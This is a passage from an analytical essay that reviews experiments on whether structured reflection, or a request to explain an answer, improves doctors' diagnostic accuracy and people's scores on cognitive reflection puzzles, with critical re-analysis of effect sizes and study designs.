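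The residents' average accuracy was 0.56 on the cases that resembled the disease in the entry and 0.70 on the cases that resembled the other disease. They also wrongly diagnosed the disease in the entry about twice as often after reading it. When they went back to the two misleading cases and reflected, their accuracy rose to 0.71.

The researchers concluded that reflection counteracted the bias. But the residents reflected only on the cases that were supposed to mislead them. If they had also reflected on the two comparison cases, their accuracy on those might have risen from 0.70 to 0.80 or more. That would suggest that reflection helps with hard cases in general and leaves the bias partly in place. Being asked again about only some cases might also have made the residents suspect that they had got those wrong.

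Availability bias has been hard to reproduce. Staal and colleagues failed to induce it in 117 residents. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, also failed to induce it in 62 residents as a whole, although those who knew less about the findings that distinguish similar diseases tended to show it.

Reflection may help with other kinds of distraction too. In their 2023 essay, Mamede and Schmidt describe experiments in which physicians read cases that differed only in how the patient behaved. The physicians made more errors when the patient behaved in a difficult way, such as aggressively, and corrected them after reflecting.

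### When a striking detail misleads

A patient has weak muscles in his limbs and takes pravastatin, a cholesterol drug that can damage muscle. A doctor may blame the drug at once and miss the real cause, an overactive thyroid. In *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features* (2012), Mamede, Splinter and colleagues wanted to know whether reflection removes this kind of error in particular.

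The data came from an earlier experiment in which 34 internal medicine residents diagnosed four cases quickly and four others by reflection. Five experienced internists sorted the diagnoses into types without knowing which ones came from reflection. They also identified the details in each case that might distract a doctor and the wrong diagnoses those details could trigger.

| Residents' diagnoses (136 in each condition) | Quick diagnosis | Reflection |
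|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58 | 71 |
| Wrong, triggered by a distracting detail | 29 | 16 |
| Wrong, but plausible | 25 | 29 |
| Wrong for other reasons | 24 | 20 |

With reflection, the residents made 13 more correct diagnoses and 13 fewer wrong diagnoses that matched a distracting detail. They made 49 other wrong diagnoses in each condition. This is what we would expect if reflection shifts doctors' attention from the distracting detail to findings they had overlooked. The 50 medical students in the same experiment did not benefit, perhaps because they knew too little to recognise those other findings.

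The match between the two figures of 13 is less conclusive than it looks. Residents reflected on different cases from those they diagnosed quickly, so the results can't show that reflection corrected any particular error. The internists also read the residents' answers before deciding which details were distracting, so hindsight may have led them to blame too many errors on those details. This shouldn't have favoured reflection, though, because they didn't know which condition each answer came from.

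### Better answers without better judgement of them

Costa Filho and colleagues tested the procedure on skin lesions, which doctors often diagnose at a glance. Sixty-one final-year medical students diagnosed 12 images of conditions including psoriasis, leprosy and melanoma. Then 33 of them reflected and 28 did the word puzzle, before all of them diagnosed the images again.

| | Reflection | Word puzzle |
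|---|---|---|
| First diagnoses correct | 46.0% | 40.5% |
| Final diagnoses correct | 49.7% | 38.4% |
| Average change, in percentage points | +3.8 | −2.1 |
| Confidence in final diagnoses | 64.3% | 58.9% |
| Calibration (0 is ideal, positive is overconfident) | +0.15 | +0.20 |

The final scores differ by 11.3 points, which Costa Filho and colleagues report as an effect size of 0.84. That is large, but the reflecting students were already 5.5 points ahead before they reflected. It is fairer to compare how much each group's score changed. Those changes differ by 5.9 points, or about two thirds of an image out of 12. Dividing this by the spread of the final scores gives an effect size of about 0.44, roughly half the reported one. The improvement is still statistically significant (p = 0.02).

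The researchers also grouped students by their current hospital placement and assigned whole groups alternately to the two conditions, instead of randomising individuals. Students on a primary care placement might have seen more rashes lately than students in obstetrics. Such a difference could explain why one group started ahead, and might also affect how much each group gained from looking again.

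Costa Filho and colleagues expected reflection to improve calibration, because a student who lists the features that don't fit should become less sure of a wrong answer. However, neither confidence nor calibration differed significantly between the groups. On the six hardest images, the reflecting students were right 23 per cent of the time but 59 per cent confident. Their calibration score on those images was +0.37, close to the other group's +0.35. At the end, the students estimated how many images they had diagnosed correctly, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with their actual scores in either group.

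This is some evidence against the idea that reflection works by exposing gaps in an explanation and so lowering the doctor's confidence. It doesn't rule the idea out, because the final ratings were for whichever diagnosis the student ended up with. A student could have lost confidence in the first answer and then felt sure of its replacement.

The students who reflected also had a larger lead on the easier images (77 per cent correct against 60) than on the harder ones (23 against 17), the reverse of the pattern among the Brazilian residents. But "easier" means only that the students did better on those images. The two groups together still got almost a third of them wrong, so they had plenty of room to improve, unlike residents facing simple cases.

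Poor calibration also makes the procedure harder to use. Steven Pauker and John Wong objected, in an editorial on the 2010 experiment with residents, that the researchers had not considered the extra time reflection takes. According to Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), they wrote that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical". Doctors can choose well when to reflect only if they have some idea which of their diagnoses are doubtful. Mamede and Schmidt cite other research suggesting that physicians have some insight into whether they are right, but these students showed little sign of it, even after reflecting.

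### Extra time and a second attempt

A resident who diagnoses a case quickly and later reflects on it also reads the case a second time, spends several more minutes on it and can change her answer. Of the experiments described here in which one group or condition followed the full procedure, only one, by Chaves, Moura and colleagues (2022), gave the comparison group both equal time with the case and a chance to answer again.

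| Experiment | Comparison | Equal time with the case? | Second answer in the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamede and colleagues (2008) | Quick diagnosis of other cases | No | No |
| *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* | The same residents' quick diagnoses | No | No |
| Mamede and colleagues (2012) | Quick diagnosis of other cases, then a word puzzle | No | No |
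| *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* | The same residents' quick diagnoses | No | No |
| Costa Filho and colleagues | Another group, with a word puzzle before the second answer | No | Yes |
| Chaves and colleagues | Another group, which reread the case and listed alternatives | Yes | Yes |

The word puzzles are only a partial control. In the 2012 analysis, residents had eight minutes per case in both conditions, but in the quick condition they had to leave time for the puzzle, so they spent less time on the patient. In the skin-lesion experiment, students who did the puzzle got slightly worse, so a short break and a chance to answer again would probably not have been enough to improve accuracy. But the puzzle doesn't separate the effect of the reflection steps from the effect of spending more time on the lesion.

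Chaves and colleagues came closer to isolating those steps. They gave 55 final-year orthopaedic residents in Brazil eight written cases of arm and hand injuries, with X-rays or other images. Each case came with a referral diagnosis, supposedly from another doctor, which was wrong in half of the cases. The residents had one minute to make a first diagnosis and five more to reconsider it. The reflection group listed the findings for and against the diagnosis, and those they would expect but didn't find, and did the same for two alternatives. The control group was only told to reread the case and name two alternatives.

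At the end, the reflection group got 50.9 per cent of the diagnoses right and the control group 46.9 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On cases with a wrong referral diagnosis, where weighing the evidence ought to help most, the reflection group scored lower (39.8 per cent against 44.6), but that difference was not significant either.

The reflection group did significantly better when the referral diagnosis was correct, with 62.0 per cent against 49.1, but it seems to have been ahead from the start. Two labels in the article's table of first and final answers appear to be swapped. If so, the residents in the reflection group accepted the correct referral diagnosis in 63.9 per cent of cases before they reflected, and reflection can't have produced their lead.

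One result does favour the procedure. Residents in the reflection group accepted the wrong referral diagnosis in 25.9 per cent of cases at first and in 17.6 per cent after reflecting, a significant drop. In the control group the figure fell from 26.8 to 21.4 per cent, which was not significant, but the two drops differ by only about three points. Residents who gave up a wrong diagnosis also often failed to find the right one. The experiment had fewer than 30 residents in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from listing the findings. Still, it suggests that rereading the case and naming alternatives may account for much of the benefit of structured reflection.

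The Rotterdam researchers' own work provides some support for this. In *Think Twice* (2020), Mamede, Hautz and colleagues had 167 physicians take a second look at difficult cases. Average accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26, with no significant difference between those who had to list evidence and those who didn't. In their 2023 essay, Mamede and Schmidt accept that a second look may do as well as the full procedure, which takes a lot of time.

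In many of the comparisons, the researchers had also asked for the first diagnosis to be made quickly. A doctor who normally checks her first impression might gain less from reflection than a resident told to hurry. This may not matter much, because hurrying made little difference to the Canadian residents.

Another problem is that the written cases contained all the information needed for the diagnosis. The doctor of the man back from Singapore could find the sore calf by rereading the notes, but if nobody had asked about his legs, she would have to think to ask. Mamede and Schmidt acknowledge that it is not yet known how useful the procedure is when physicians must gather the findings themselves.

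### Why this is not evidence for a bare request

Even if the procedure did cause the improvement in all of these experiments, that wouldn't show that "Explain your diagnosis" works, because that request alone doesn't require contrary evidence or alternatives. The doctor who explained her pneumonia diagnosis, for example, had completed only the first two steps of the procedure.

Mamede and Schmidt think the missing steps are important. In their 2017 review, they argue that people tend to keep a plausible first explanation unless they meet strong enough evidence against it, so reflection has to interfere with the original reasoning. They contrast gains of around 40 per cent on complex cases after structured reflection with a gain of around 10 per cent among dermatologists whom researchers simply asked to review their diagnoses. This comparison is weak because the two kinds of study involved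 different doctors and cases. They also describe an experiment on heart tracings that provides better evidence. Physicians who checked their diagnoses improved only if they had a checklist of features to look for.

They also describe an experiment in which residents examined a simulator that reproduces heart and lung signs, made a diagnosis and then verified it with a checklist. The residents improved if they could examine the simulator again, but not if they had to rely on what they had already noticed. This suggests that a doctor who writes an explanation without going back to the patient or the notes may gain very little from it.

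Doctors seldom reconsider a diagnosis by choice. In another study in the review, physicians were free to revise any diagnosis but reconsidered only 8 per cent, although about 40 per cent were wrong. Average accuracy on the reconsidered diagnoses rose from 0.64 to 0.90, but there were so few of them that the physicians' overall score rose only from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2. A simple request to explain the diagnosis would at least make every doctor stop and write something, but it might not make them look for evidence against it. None of the experiments in which structured reflection helped compared it with such a request.

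## Why have other trials of reflection found little or no gain?

A doctor who reconsiders a diagnosis may correct a mistake or abandon the right answer. Kathryn Lambe, David Hevey and Brendan Kelly counted both outcomes in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, and the students in their trial changed more diagnoses from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

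The researchers gave 186 fourth- and fifth-year students in Dublin four written cases based on real patients, with diagnoses such as appendicitis and colon cancer. A control group wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind. Two other groups did the same and then worked through structured reflection, in which the researchers asked one group for two alternative diagnoses and the other for six. The researchers assigned students to groups by handing out the case booklets at random, and everyone had an hour for the four cases.

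| Group | First diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the student's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Reflection with two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Reflection with six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

The groups' final scores did not differ significantly. A trial with about 60 students per group can miss a small benefit, but in this one the two reflection groups combined scored lower on average than the control group. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference, based on the published averages and spreads, runs from 13 points below the control group to 2 points above it.

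The control students could name only one disease, so the reflecting students were expected to have the right one somewhere on their list more often. They listed the correct diagnosis in about 70 per cent of cases but chose it in little more than 40 per cent, so in nearly 30 per cent of cases a student thought of the right disease and still settled on another. This casts some doubt on the idea that a prompt works mainly by getting people to consider alternatives. Asking for six alternatives instead of two also made no difference, although the students asked for six came up with only three on average.

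The students kept their first diagnosis 83 per cent of the time. Across both reflection groups, they changed 30 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 40 right diagnoses to wrong ones. These counts don't quite match the averages in the table. In the group asked for six alternatives, students changed 14 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 14 right diagnoses to wrong ones, yet the average fell by four points, perhaps because the researchers marked a missing final answer as wrong.

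### The arithmetic of a second look

Suppose that a doctor gets a share *a* of her first diagnoses right. On a second look she repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Out of 100 cases, 100(1 − a) start out wrong, and she repairs 100(1 − a)r of them. Another 100a start out right, and she spoils 100as of those. Her accuracy therefore changes by

(1 − a)r − as

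When she reflects, a doctor might correct 20 per cent of her errors but change 5 per cent of her correct diagnoses to wrong ones. If she is initially right on 90 per cent of a set of easy cases, her accuracy changes by 0.1 × 0.20 − 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.025, a loss of 2.5 percentage points. If she is initially right on 30 per cent of a set of hard cases, it changes by 0.7 × 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.05 = +0.125, a gain of 12.5 points. She reconsiders equally well in both sets, but in the easy one she has few errors to correct and many correct diagnoses to lose.

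A second look improves accuracy only if r/s is greater than a/(1 − a). On the easy set, she would have to be more than nine times as likely to repair a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one. On the hard set, her accuracy can improve even if she is somewhat more likely to spoil a right diagnosis than to repair a wrong one.

However, hard cases are often hard because the doctor doesn't know the disease, and then *r* will also be low. If she can repair only 2 per cent of her errors on the hard set, the change is 0.014 − 0.015 = −0.001, so the benefit disappears.

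*Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015) provides real values for these quantities. This is the study mentioned earlier, in which physicians could revise any diagnosis but changed only 8 per cent. Monteiro and colleagues gave 47 residents in Hamilton, Ontario, 16 cases and encouraged them to work quickly. They then asked the residents to reconsider all the evidence and confirm or change each diagnosis, without telling them how to go about it.

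At first, the residents got 309 of 745 diagnoses fully right, so *a* is 0.415. Of the other 436, which include partly correct answers, they repaired 16, so *r* is 0.037. They spoiled 3 of the 309, so *s* is 0.010. The formula gives 0.585 × 0.037 − 0.415 × 0.010, or about +0.017, which is a net gain of 13 correct diagnoses out of 745.

| | Residents in Hamilton | Reflecting students in Dublin (approximate) |
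|---|---|---|
| First diagnoses right (a) | 41.5% | 47% |
| Wrong diagnoses repaired (r) | 3.7% | 14% |
| Right diagnoses spoiled (s) | 1.0% | 21% |
| Change in accuracy | +1.7 points | −2.4 points |

The two trials therefore showed little benefit for different reasons. The residents hardly ever changed a correct answer to a wrong one, but they also left nearly all their errors uncorrected. The students, who had to fill in a form for every case, corrected a larger share of their errors but changed even more of their correct answers to wrong ones. A prompt that makes people reconsider more often will not improve accuracy unless they can also tell which diagnoses need changing.

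The residents had some ability to tell which diagnoses needed revising. The ones they revised had initially averaged 0.64 out of 2, compared with 1.25 for those they kept. Hess and colleagues (2015) also found some of this ability among residents taking an exam with 80 diagnosis questions. They changed 9.6 answers on average, and a change from wrong to right was almost twice as likely as one from right to wrong. If they never changed one wrong answer to another, the net gain would be about three questions. But an exam of this sort lists the correct answer among the options, whereas a doctor reconsidering a diagnosis has to come up with it herself.

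### What physicians looked for the second time

In *Think Twice*, Mamede and colleagues studied what physicians need to do when they reconsider a diagnosis. They recruited physicians in Bern who had just taken the Swiss certification exam in internal medicine. The physicians diagnosed eight difficult cases, and after each diagnosis they saw the same case again and gave a final answer. One group received no further instructions. Before giving their final answer, the other groups had to list findings that supported their initial diagnosis, findings that spoke against it, or both.

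| Task before the final diagnosis | First score (0 to 1) | Final score | Gain | Seconds spent on the second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 79 |
| List supporting findings | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 108 |
| List contrary findings | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 117 |
| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 129 |

Mamede and colleagues had expected contrary evidence to be especially useful because it should weaken a wrong first impression. The physicians who looked for it gained no more than the others. Since the gains did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.15), the researchers concluded that simply returning to the case was enough.

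The data don't quite support that. Accuracy rose significantly in the four groups combined, but the physicians without instructions gained only 0.02, while the three groups that made lists gained nearly 0.06 on average. With about 40 physicians in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference of that size. All four groups also saw the case again, so the trial can't separate the effect of rereading from the effect of answering a second time.

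The group that listed only supporting findings had the largest gain, though its lead may well be due to chance. Its task was close to simply explaining a diagnosis, since most people asked to do that will give the findings that fit. The result gives no sign that collecting support for a first diagnosis made these physicians cling to it, which would be a danger if people mostly use reflection to rationalize.

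### What the pooled estimates add

Single trials are noisy, so researchers combine them in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to more precise results. Two meta-analyses are relevant to reflection, and the estimated benefit in one is nearly twice that in the other.

Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019) reviewed 44 studies, published between 2000 and 2016, of ways to improve diagnostic decisions, including workshops, checklists, feedback and instructions to think analytically. Because of weaknesses in the studies' methods, the reviewers could pool results only for reflection. The effect size for guided reflection was 0.38, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.23 to 0.52. Mamede and Schmidt note that the reviewers found only 23 studies of reflection with sufficient controls.

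In *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022) pooled 29 controlled experiments with 2,732 students and professionals to find out whether tools that doctors could use at work improve their diagnoses. They included any tool meant to aid clinical reasoning.

The results varied a great deal between studies. I², the proportion of this variation beyond what chance would produce, was 70 per cent. In three of the studies, people were trained with the tool before its effect was measured. Without those studies, I² fell to 38 per cent and the pooled effect was 0.20, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.29.

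The Dublin students' scores had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so an effect of 0.38 would equal nine to ten points and an effect of 0.20 five points.

The estimates differ partly because the reviews pooled different studies. Structured reflection may work better than the average reasoning tool, so pooling all tools would give a lower figure. Staal and colleagues also left out tools designed for teaching, which earlier reviews had mixed with tools for use on the job. Prakash and colleagues stopped at 2016, before the trials in Dublin and Bern, while the later search ran to October 2021. The two intervals overlap between 0.23 and 0.29, so chance could also account for some of the gap.

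The lower estimate is probably the better guide to what a prompt would do on a ward, because it concerns help with the case at hand. Staal and colleagues call the improvement small but clinically important. Their suggestion that hospitals could use such tools routinely seems premature. Several of the successful experiments compared a considered answer with a hurried one, and pooling makes the average more precise without removing a flaw that many studies share. The interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, so a particular tool in a particular hospital could do noticeably better or worse. The meta-analysis identified no factor that was associated with larger gains.

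### Cases that are too easy or too hard

Lambe and colleagues' control students may already have been reasoning carefully. The researchers also suggest that their choice of cases explains the result. Earlier researchers had seen gains only on complex cases, and none of the cases in this trial had a complex structure with a secondary diagnosis to find.

But the students got fewer than half of these cases right, so they had many errors to correct. Mamede and colleagues note that the cases in other unsuccessful trials were not straightforward either. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain why some trials worked and others didn't.

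The difficulty of cases relative to a person's knowledge might explain why some trials found little or no gain. Mamede and Schmidt describe an experiment in which residents showed the familiar pattern of gaining from reflection on complex cases but not on simple ones. On the same kinds of cases, reflection helped medical students substantially with the simple ones, but they did worse on the complex ones when they reflected than when they answered intuitively. The students probably knew too little to repair their errors on the complex cases, so *r* in the formula was low.

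Monteiro and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. They argue that residents who knew the disease were mostly right the first time, and that those who didn't had no further knowledge to draw on. This is plausible, but the residents spent an average of only 17 seconds per case on the second look, compared with 97 on the first. Some of them may have had useful knowledge that they didn't use.

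The explanation is also a little too convenient, because researchers can say after any failed trial that the cases were too easy or too hard for the participants. It would be more convincing if someone measured in advance what each participant knew and predicted which cases they would diagnose more accurately after reflection.

The cause of error also differs between cases. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) separates anchoring (staying too close to one's starting point) from confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). On this account, naming several possible diagnoses early may be enough to reduce anchoring, while confirmation bias often calls for a deliberate search for contrary evidence. Experiments that include errors of both kinds would then give mixed results. The Bern trial doesn't support this account especially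 well, since looking for contrary findings had no particular advantage, but nobody established which bias, if either, caused those physicians' errors.

Choosing cases that provoke bias does not guarantee a benefit either. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial that used such cases with medical professionals in Britain, Ireland and North America. It tested SLOW, a mnemonic intended to make doctors pause and think again. The mnemonic made no difference to diagnostic accuracy, according to *Diagnostic Reboot*, a later proposal for improving diagnostic reasoning.

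### Time, and another look at the notes

The physicians in Bern spent about two minutes on their second look, while those in the earlier, more successful experiments spent five to seven. Mamede and colleagues suggest that this is why the Bern physicians gained less, about 20 per cent of their starting score compared with 40 per cent or more. The eight cases came from those earlier experiments, so unsuitable cases are an unlikely reason for the smaller gain. The shorter procedure also left out alternative diagnoses.

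In Dublin, however, students asked for six alternatives did no better than those asked for two. Both groups could spend up to 15 minutes on each case, but they had the same hour, so asking for six may have left less time for each alternative. The time required is also a serious drawback. Monteiro and colleagues point out that participants using the full procedure in one experiment needed two hours for 16 written cases.

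Seeing the case again may matter more than the amount of time. Monteiro and colleagues tested this by showing half of their residents the full case on the second look and the other half only the main complaint and a photograph. Residents who saw the full case made more revisions (38 versus 22). The article reports these figures as percentages, but they are almost certainly counts, because they add up to 60, the total number of revisions. Accuracy did not differ between the two groups.

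With 17 seconds per case, though, most of the residents who had the notes can't have reread them properly, so the comparison shows only that having the notes on screen is not enough. The Dublin students had their cases in front of them throughout and didn't benefit either.

Weaker evidence from ordinary coursework suggests that going back to the notes is useful. The students studied by Waechter and colleagues opened the patient's history an average of 3.5 times in cases they diagnosed correctly and 2.8 times in cases they got wrong. The students chose how often to reopen it, so the more diligent ones may have both checked the history more often and diagnosed more accurately.

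Mamede and colleagues also suggest that reflection works when people use it to check a diagnosis they have already made, and fails when they are told to be reflective from the start. That fits Norman and colleagues' instruction to be careful and thorough. It also fits an experiment they describe, in which physicians who summarised the case and listed alternatives before choosing a diagnosis did no better than those who trusted their first impression. It doesn't fit the trials in Dublin and Hamilton, where participants committed to a diagnosis before they reconsidered it.

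### Comparison groups and research groups

The choice of comparison can make reflection look better than it is. In Bern and Hamilton, the researchers measured improvement against each person's own quick first answer, so the gains of 4 and 1.7 points include whatever people would have gained from any second attempt. In Dublin, the control students gave one answer and couldn't revise it, which should have favoured the groups that reflected. Since these comparisons were lenient, they can't explain why the three trials found so little. Lenient comparisons may, however, explain part of the success of other trials, especially as Chaves and colleagues found no significant overall advantage for the full procedure when their control group also had time to reread and answer again.

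The people who developed structured reflection also ran most of the experiments that support it. Lambe and colleagues cite five studies that had made it look like the most consistently successful method, and four of them came from Mamede, Schmidt and their collaborators. Mamede and Schmidt acknowledge that most research on deliberate reflection comes from their own programme. Even without dishonesty, developers may choose cases that suit their method or explain it better to participants.

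A different team ran the fifth study and found that the procedure improved fourth-year students' performance in a practical exam. Mamede worked with Staal and colleagues in the Netherlands on the 2022 meta-analysis, but that meta-analysis gave the lower estimate. Her group also published the modest gain from Bern and reported that, contrary to its expectation, the type of reflection made no significant difference.

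The sceptics also have a position to defend. Monteiro's co-authors included Norman and Sherbino, who had already reported that slowing down did not benefit residents, and the article they wrote with Monteiro recommends building up knowledge instead. Their instructions allowed residents to do almost nothing on the second look, while the developers' instructions required them to work through every finding.

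## Does a bare request to explain improve answers to reasoning problems?

In two large online experiments, people who had to explain their answers to short puzzles got more right than people who only answered. The gain was moderate in the first experiment and less than half as large in the second. Unlike most of the medical trials, these experiments tested the request to explain by itself.

Puzzles suit this kind of test because each has one correct answer that most adults can work out. Wrong answers rarely come from missing knowledge, whereas wrong diagnoses often do. Puzzles are also cheap to give to thousands of people, so researchers can detect effects that a trial with 40 physicians per group would miss.

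### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

The best-known puzzles of this kind come from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), three questions that Frederick introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005). In the bat-and-ball puzzle, the tempting answer is ten cents, but the right answer is five. Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American students. A third got every question wrong, and only 17 per cent got all three right.

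Like doctors who are confident in a wrong diagnosis, people who gave the intuitive but wrong answer to the bat-and-ball question thought it was easy. They estimated that 92 per cent of people would solve it, while those who had solved it estimated 62 per cent.

The CRT-2 is a later test with four questions. It depends less on arithmetic, and fewer people have seen it before. One question asks what place you are in if you are running a race and pass the person in second place. The correct answer is second, because you have taken that person's place. The tempting answer is "first", which made up more than a third of the answers to this question in the study that introduced the test.

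Mistakes on these puzzles are probably easier to correct than mistakes in diagnosis. Frederick found that nearly everyone who avoided "10 cents" answered "5 cents", so noticing the error was almost the same as solving the problem. But the orthopaedic residents in Chaves and colleagues' experiment often gave up a wrong diagnosis without finding the right one.

People also seem to keep a correct answer to a puzzle once they have it. On Frederick's answer sheets, "10 cents" often appeared crossed out beside "5 cents", but never the other way round. In the formula for a second look, this would make *s*, the share of right answers that people change to wrong ones, close to zero. The students in Dublin changed about a fifth of their correct diagnoses to wrong ones when they reflected. A prompt should therefore improve accuracy more on puzzles than on diagnoses.

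### One sentence of justification

*Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020) compared several ways of getting people to reflect. Earlier experiments on justification had mostly tested whether it reduces framing effects, which are changes in choice caused by describing the same options differently. Isler and colleagues instead used the CRT-2, where they could count correct answers. They randomly assigned 1,748 adults in the United Kingdom to seven conditions. Everyone could earn an extra 20 pence by following the instructions.

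In the justification condition, participants typed their answer to each question and used a box on the same screen to explain their reasoning in at least one sentence. They submitted the two together, so anyone who noticed a mistake while writing could still change the answer.

| Condition | What participants did | Effect size against the test alone | Effect size against neutral writing | Average seconds on the CRT-2 |
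|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | Took the CRT-2 | – | – | 75 |
| Neutral writing | First described an object in four sentences | – | – | 77 |
| Voluntary delay | Saw a request to think for at least 20 seconds per question | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) | 91 |
| Memory | First described a time when careful reasoning had paid off | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) | 72 |
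| Justification | Explained each answer | 0.47 | 0.40 | 250 |
| Debiasing training | First learned about three common biases | 0.52 | 0.45 | 82 |
| Training and justification | Did both | 0.54 | 0.47 | 221 |

The fairer figure for justification is 0.40, because the justification group had also done the neutral writing task before the test. Based on the spread of scores in the delay group, that is a gain of a little under half a question out of four, which is substantial for such a small request.

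The debiasing training took a few minutes. Participants answered three questions, including how many of each animal Moses took on the ark (the ark was Noah's). After each question they saw the correct answer and an explanation of the bias. They then summarised what they had learned and were instructed to rely on reflection in the test that followed.

Isler and colleagues expected training and justification to work best together, because people could apply their training while they explained their answers. But adding justification to the training made almost no difference (d = 0.04, not significant), even though the trained participants averaged roughly 2.9 out of 4 and still had room to improve. Perhaps both methods mostly put people on guard against a trick, and someone who has just fallen for the question about Moses may already be on guard before being asked to justify an answer.

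### A larger experiment with a smaller gain

Two of the same researchers ran a bigger comparison two years later. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, divided 3,667 people among 18 conditions. Two were controls, eight were meant to encourage reflection and six to encourage intuition. In the last two, people gave a quick answer and then a considered one.

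The test had five multiple-choice questions, three of them from the original CRT. The fourth tested whether people judge an argument by its logic or by whether they believe its conclusion. The fifth tested whether they realise that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone.

People who had to explain their answers did better than the two control groups combined, but only by d = 0.19, or about 0.3 of a question out of five. When each control group was compared separately, the difference was significant for only one. The full debiasing training again did much better, with an effect size of 0.58, and a shorter version reached 0.31.

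Paying people 20 pence for each correct answer had an effect of 0.18, almost the same as asking for an explanation. People asked to explain may therefore have improved slightly only because they tried a little harder. Telling people to rely on reason had no significant effect, as with the residents whom Norman and colleagues told to be careful and thorough. In an experiment published in 2020, Lawson, Larrick and Soll also found that prompts to think slowly had only a limited benefit.

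### Which mistakes did explaining prevent?

According to dual-process theory, a justification prompt should mainly help people resist the tempting answer. Isler and Yilmaz could check this because each of the three CRT questions offered the correct answer, the tempting one and two other wrong ones. This separated people who chose the tempting answer from those who made a different error, such as answering that the ball costs seven cents.

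Justification was the only condition that significantly reduced these other errors. People who explained their answers also chose fewer tempting ones, but that reduction was not significant. At least part of the gain therefore came from preventing ordinary slips, which is some evidence against the idea that a bare request works by making people override their intuition.

Preventing these other errors can't account for the whole gain, though. The control groups made an average of 0.23 of them per person, so preventing every one would account for only 0.23 of the roughly 0.3 extra correct answers. Explaining probably also reduced the tempting errors, but by too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

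### Explaining an answer after giving it

A doctor who fills in a box marked "Explain your diagnosis" has usually made the diagnosis already. In the closest matching condition of Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, people were first told to answer each question within five seconds. They then saw their answer again and had to wait at least ten seconds and explain their reasoning as they confirmed or changed it. Another group did the same without explaining their reasoning.

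Those who explained took a median of 41 seconds over the second answer, compared with 14 seconds for the others, but their scores were not significantly different. Both groups did better on their second answers than on their first, though neither scored higher than the control groups, who answered only once and were not hurried.

The improvement from first to second answer was d = 0.51 in both groups. Without the control groups, a researcher might have concluded that explaining had a medium-sized benefit, when at most it had helped people recover from being rushed. Several of the medical experiments on reflection measured improvement this way, by comparing first and second answers without such a control.

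Each of these groups had only about 200 people, so the experiment could have missed a gain as small as 0.19. Still, it does not support the idea that people benefit from explaining an answer they have already committed to. Explaining may work better while the answer is still open, as it was in the 2020 experiment.

### Why was the second gain smaller?

The most likely reason is that doing well on the two tests takes different skills. Isler and colleagues acknowledge that the CRT-2 depends a good deal on careful reading. Someone explaining the race question might begin, "I passed the person in second place, so I took their place", which leads almost automatically to the correct answer. The question also takes some reasoning, because one has to realise that another runner is still ahead.

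In the bat-and-ball question, by contrast, a person can write "$1.10 minus $1.00 is ten cents" and feel finished, having explained the wrong answer without revealing the mistake. The doctor who explained her pneumonia diagnosis was in the same position. If diagnosis is more like the bat-and-ball question than the race question, the smaller figure is the better guide for diagnosis.

The results may also differ because many people have already seen the original CRT, and someone who remembers the answers has nothing to gain from explaining them. Chance may have inflated the first result or reduced the second. Differences in test quality are a less likely reason, because answers to the later test's questions were more consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.70, compared with 0.54), and a more reliable test should normally make a real effect look larger.

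The same research team ran both experiments and recruited people in the same country through the same website. Results from another team, with other kinds of problems, would make it easier to say which estimate is typical.

### More time, or a better use of it?

In the 2020 experiment, people who justified their answers spent an average of 250 seconds on the CRT-2, compared with 77 seconds in the neutral writing group. They presumably spent much of that time typing, but they also had the questions in front of them for longer, and the extra time might account for the whole improvement.

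The voluntary delay is very weak evidence against this. Asking people to take at least 20 seconds per question did not improve their scores, but the neutral writing group already took about 19 seconds, so the request was for only about one more second. The delay group averaged about 23 seconds per question, and 45 per cent of its members ignored the 20-second minimum at least once. Over the whole test, the delay group spent 14 seconds longer than the neutral writing group, compared with 173 seconds longer for those who explained their answers.

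Participants who kept to the delay on every question did score higher than those who didn't, by 2.70 to 2.02 out of 4. Isler and colleagues rightly don't attribute the difference to the delay, since people who read instructions carefully are also more likely to read a trick question carefully.

In the 2022 experiment, Isler and Yilmaz prevented people from submitting an answer for either 10 or 20 seconds. The median time per question was 20 seconds with the shorter delay and 28 seconds with the longer one, and neither delay improved scores. People could not ignore the delay as they could an instruction, so a brief pause by itself is unlikely to be enough to improve answers.

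It doesn't rule out a benefit from longer delays, and it doesn't show what people were doing while they waited. Someone who has already chosen "10 cents" can spend 20 seconds thinking about something else, but it is hard to write an explanation of the answer without thinking about the question.

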